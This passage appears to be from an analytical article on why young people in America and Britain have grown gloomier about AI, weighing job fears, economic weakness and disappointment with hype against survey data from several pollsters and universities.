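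One difficulty is that young people thought AI could replace them well before they became so gloomy. In 2024, Public First asked Britons to rate from 0 to 10 how likely it was that AI or a robot could do their job as well as them within 20 years. Those aged 18 to 24 gave an average of 5.2, and those aged 65 and over gave 3.0. GlobeScan's survey also found that young Americans were among the most alarmed in the world by the summer of 2025. The fear may have become more immediate since then. Getting no replies to job applications this year is harder for a student to live with than the idea that a machine will do her job in 2044.

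Expecting job losses also doesn't always make people pessimistic about AI. Young Indians are more likely than older ones to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, yet India is still one of the most hopeful countries. In Britain, King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* lists male undergraduates, along with employers, among the groups most excited about AI's benefits, even though students are about to look for their first jobs. Perhaps these students expect to know how to use AI when others don't.

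AI may also be getting the blame for a weak economy. *Public concern over employment and AI is rising*, by the Work Foundation, a think tank at Lancaster University, reports that 54% of British adults are worried about employment, up 13 points from a year earlier. Over the past year 12% of employers had made redundancies, and real wages were beginning to stagnate. One in three adults, and nearly half of those under 50, thought AI could put their own job at risk. Most people under 50 found their first job long ago, so the worry extends well beyond new graduates.

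If young Americans are unhappy about nearly everything, that could well explain why they think poorly of AI companies, but it is less useful for explaining why they thought worse of AI in 2026 than in 2025. A lasting bad mood can't explain a sudden change, and young people's views of capitalism had not obviously worsened between November 2025 and August 2026. Axios' *Youth poll* (2026) found that 47% of those under 35 had a positive or neutral view of capitalism, compared with 68% for socialism. In the November 2025 poll, the figures were 40% and 67%. That poll covered only college students, so the comparison is rough.

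Ipsos suggests that enthusiasm fell in Britain because AI has not lived up to the hype, which is almost the opposite of the jobs explanation. Disappointment could explain the drop, since only about a third of Britons say AI has profoundly changed their daily lives. But it doesn't explain why more young Americans expect AI to destroy jobs, because people who find a technology disappointing should worry less about losing jobs to it.

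Fear about jobs is probably the largest reason for the change among young Americans, but the only evidence is that the two moved together. If worry about their own careers were the main cause, young people's expectations for their own lives should have fallen at least as far as their expectations for society. Public First asks about both, but the press reports give the score for people's own lives only for all adults. Among all adults, that score fell less than the score for society. Nobody seems to have compared young people looking for a first job with people of the same age who already have one.

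King's College London is in a good position to test how much the job market affects students' views of AI. Its April 2026 survey, which had separate samples of 1,000 people aged 16 to 29 and 1,000 university students, was the first wave of a tracker that will repeat the questions. If students become more hopeful about AI when graduate hiring picks up, the job market was probably behind much of their pessimism. If they stay pessimistic despite the recovery, the cause is more likely to be another concern about AI, such as misinformation or its use of resources.
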